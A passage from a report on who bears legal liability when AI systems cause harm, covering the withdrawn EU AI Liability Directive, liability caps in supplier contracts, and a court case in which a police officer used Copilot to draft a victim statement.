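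The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault, and it could have covered losses such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. Each country's ordinary law therefore still governs such claims.

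### Contracts that shift the risk

Suppliers often use contracts to move risk to their customers. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individuals, for example, required users to check output for accuracy and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the previous twelve months' fees. Business contracts vary more, because large customers can negotiate. A supplier may also disclaim responsibility for the quality of the customer's data, as Palantir did after Minab.

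Suppose a hospital pays €200,000 a year for diagnostic software under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. A court orders the hospital to pay an injured patient €3 million. Even if the software caused the whole error, the hospital can recover at most €200,000 under the contract, so the hospital or its insurer must pay the remaining €2.8 million.

The patient never signed that contract, and under the new directive a supplier cannot use contract terms to limit its liability to an injured person. The patient could therefore sue the supplier for the full loss, which gives suppliers a reason to improve their software that the hospital's contract does not provide.

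A contract divides risk between customer and supplier much as the military divides it between supported and supporting commanders, but no common superior makes sure that the division is sensible. A small clinic may have to accept sole responsibility for checking the AI's output, even if only the supplier has the test data. Like the relief headquarters, the clinic should at least ask for those data and for the supplier to be obliged to report faults found at other hospitals.

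### Who pays, and who finds out

In these cases, the professional, the firm or the client paid most of the money. Insurance may spread the cost, but the insurer can then raise the premium or refuse to cover AI. The supplier is harder to hold liable because a claimant has to prove what went wrong inside the software, whereas a careless professional has often signed the work. This may change for injured patients in Europe once courts apply the new directive. For financial losses, the outcome will still usually depend on the customer's contract.

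People can bring a claim only if they know that something went wrong, and it helps greatly to know that AI played a part. Opponents find lawyers' mistakes because they have a reason to check every citation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The bureau searched published judgments, so it could not find cases that settled or problems that nobody noticed.

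In one of the 25, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in a serious assault case. The officer asked for a victim statement that would make a judge "weep" and achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but dismissed the offender's challenge to a four-year sentence. A defendant who reads such a statement is unlikely to recognise that software wrote it.

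Patients are in a worse position because no opposing party checks the radiologist's work. The EU AI Act will require many organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system helped to make a decision about them, but most diagnostic devices fall outside that duty. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient must present a plausible claim before a court will order disclosure, which is difficult if the medical file does not mention AI. Hospitals could solve much of this problem by recording in each file which system the doctor consulted, what it recommended and whether the doctor followed it. This would also create evidence against the hospitals, so few are likely to do it unless a regulator or insurer insists.
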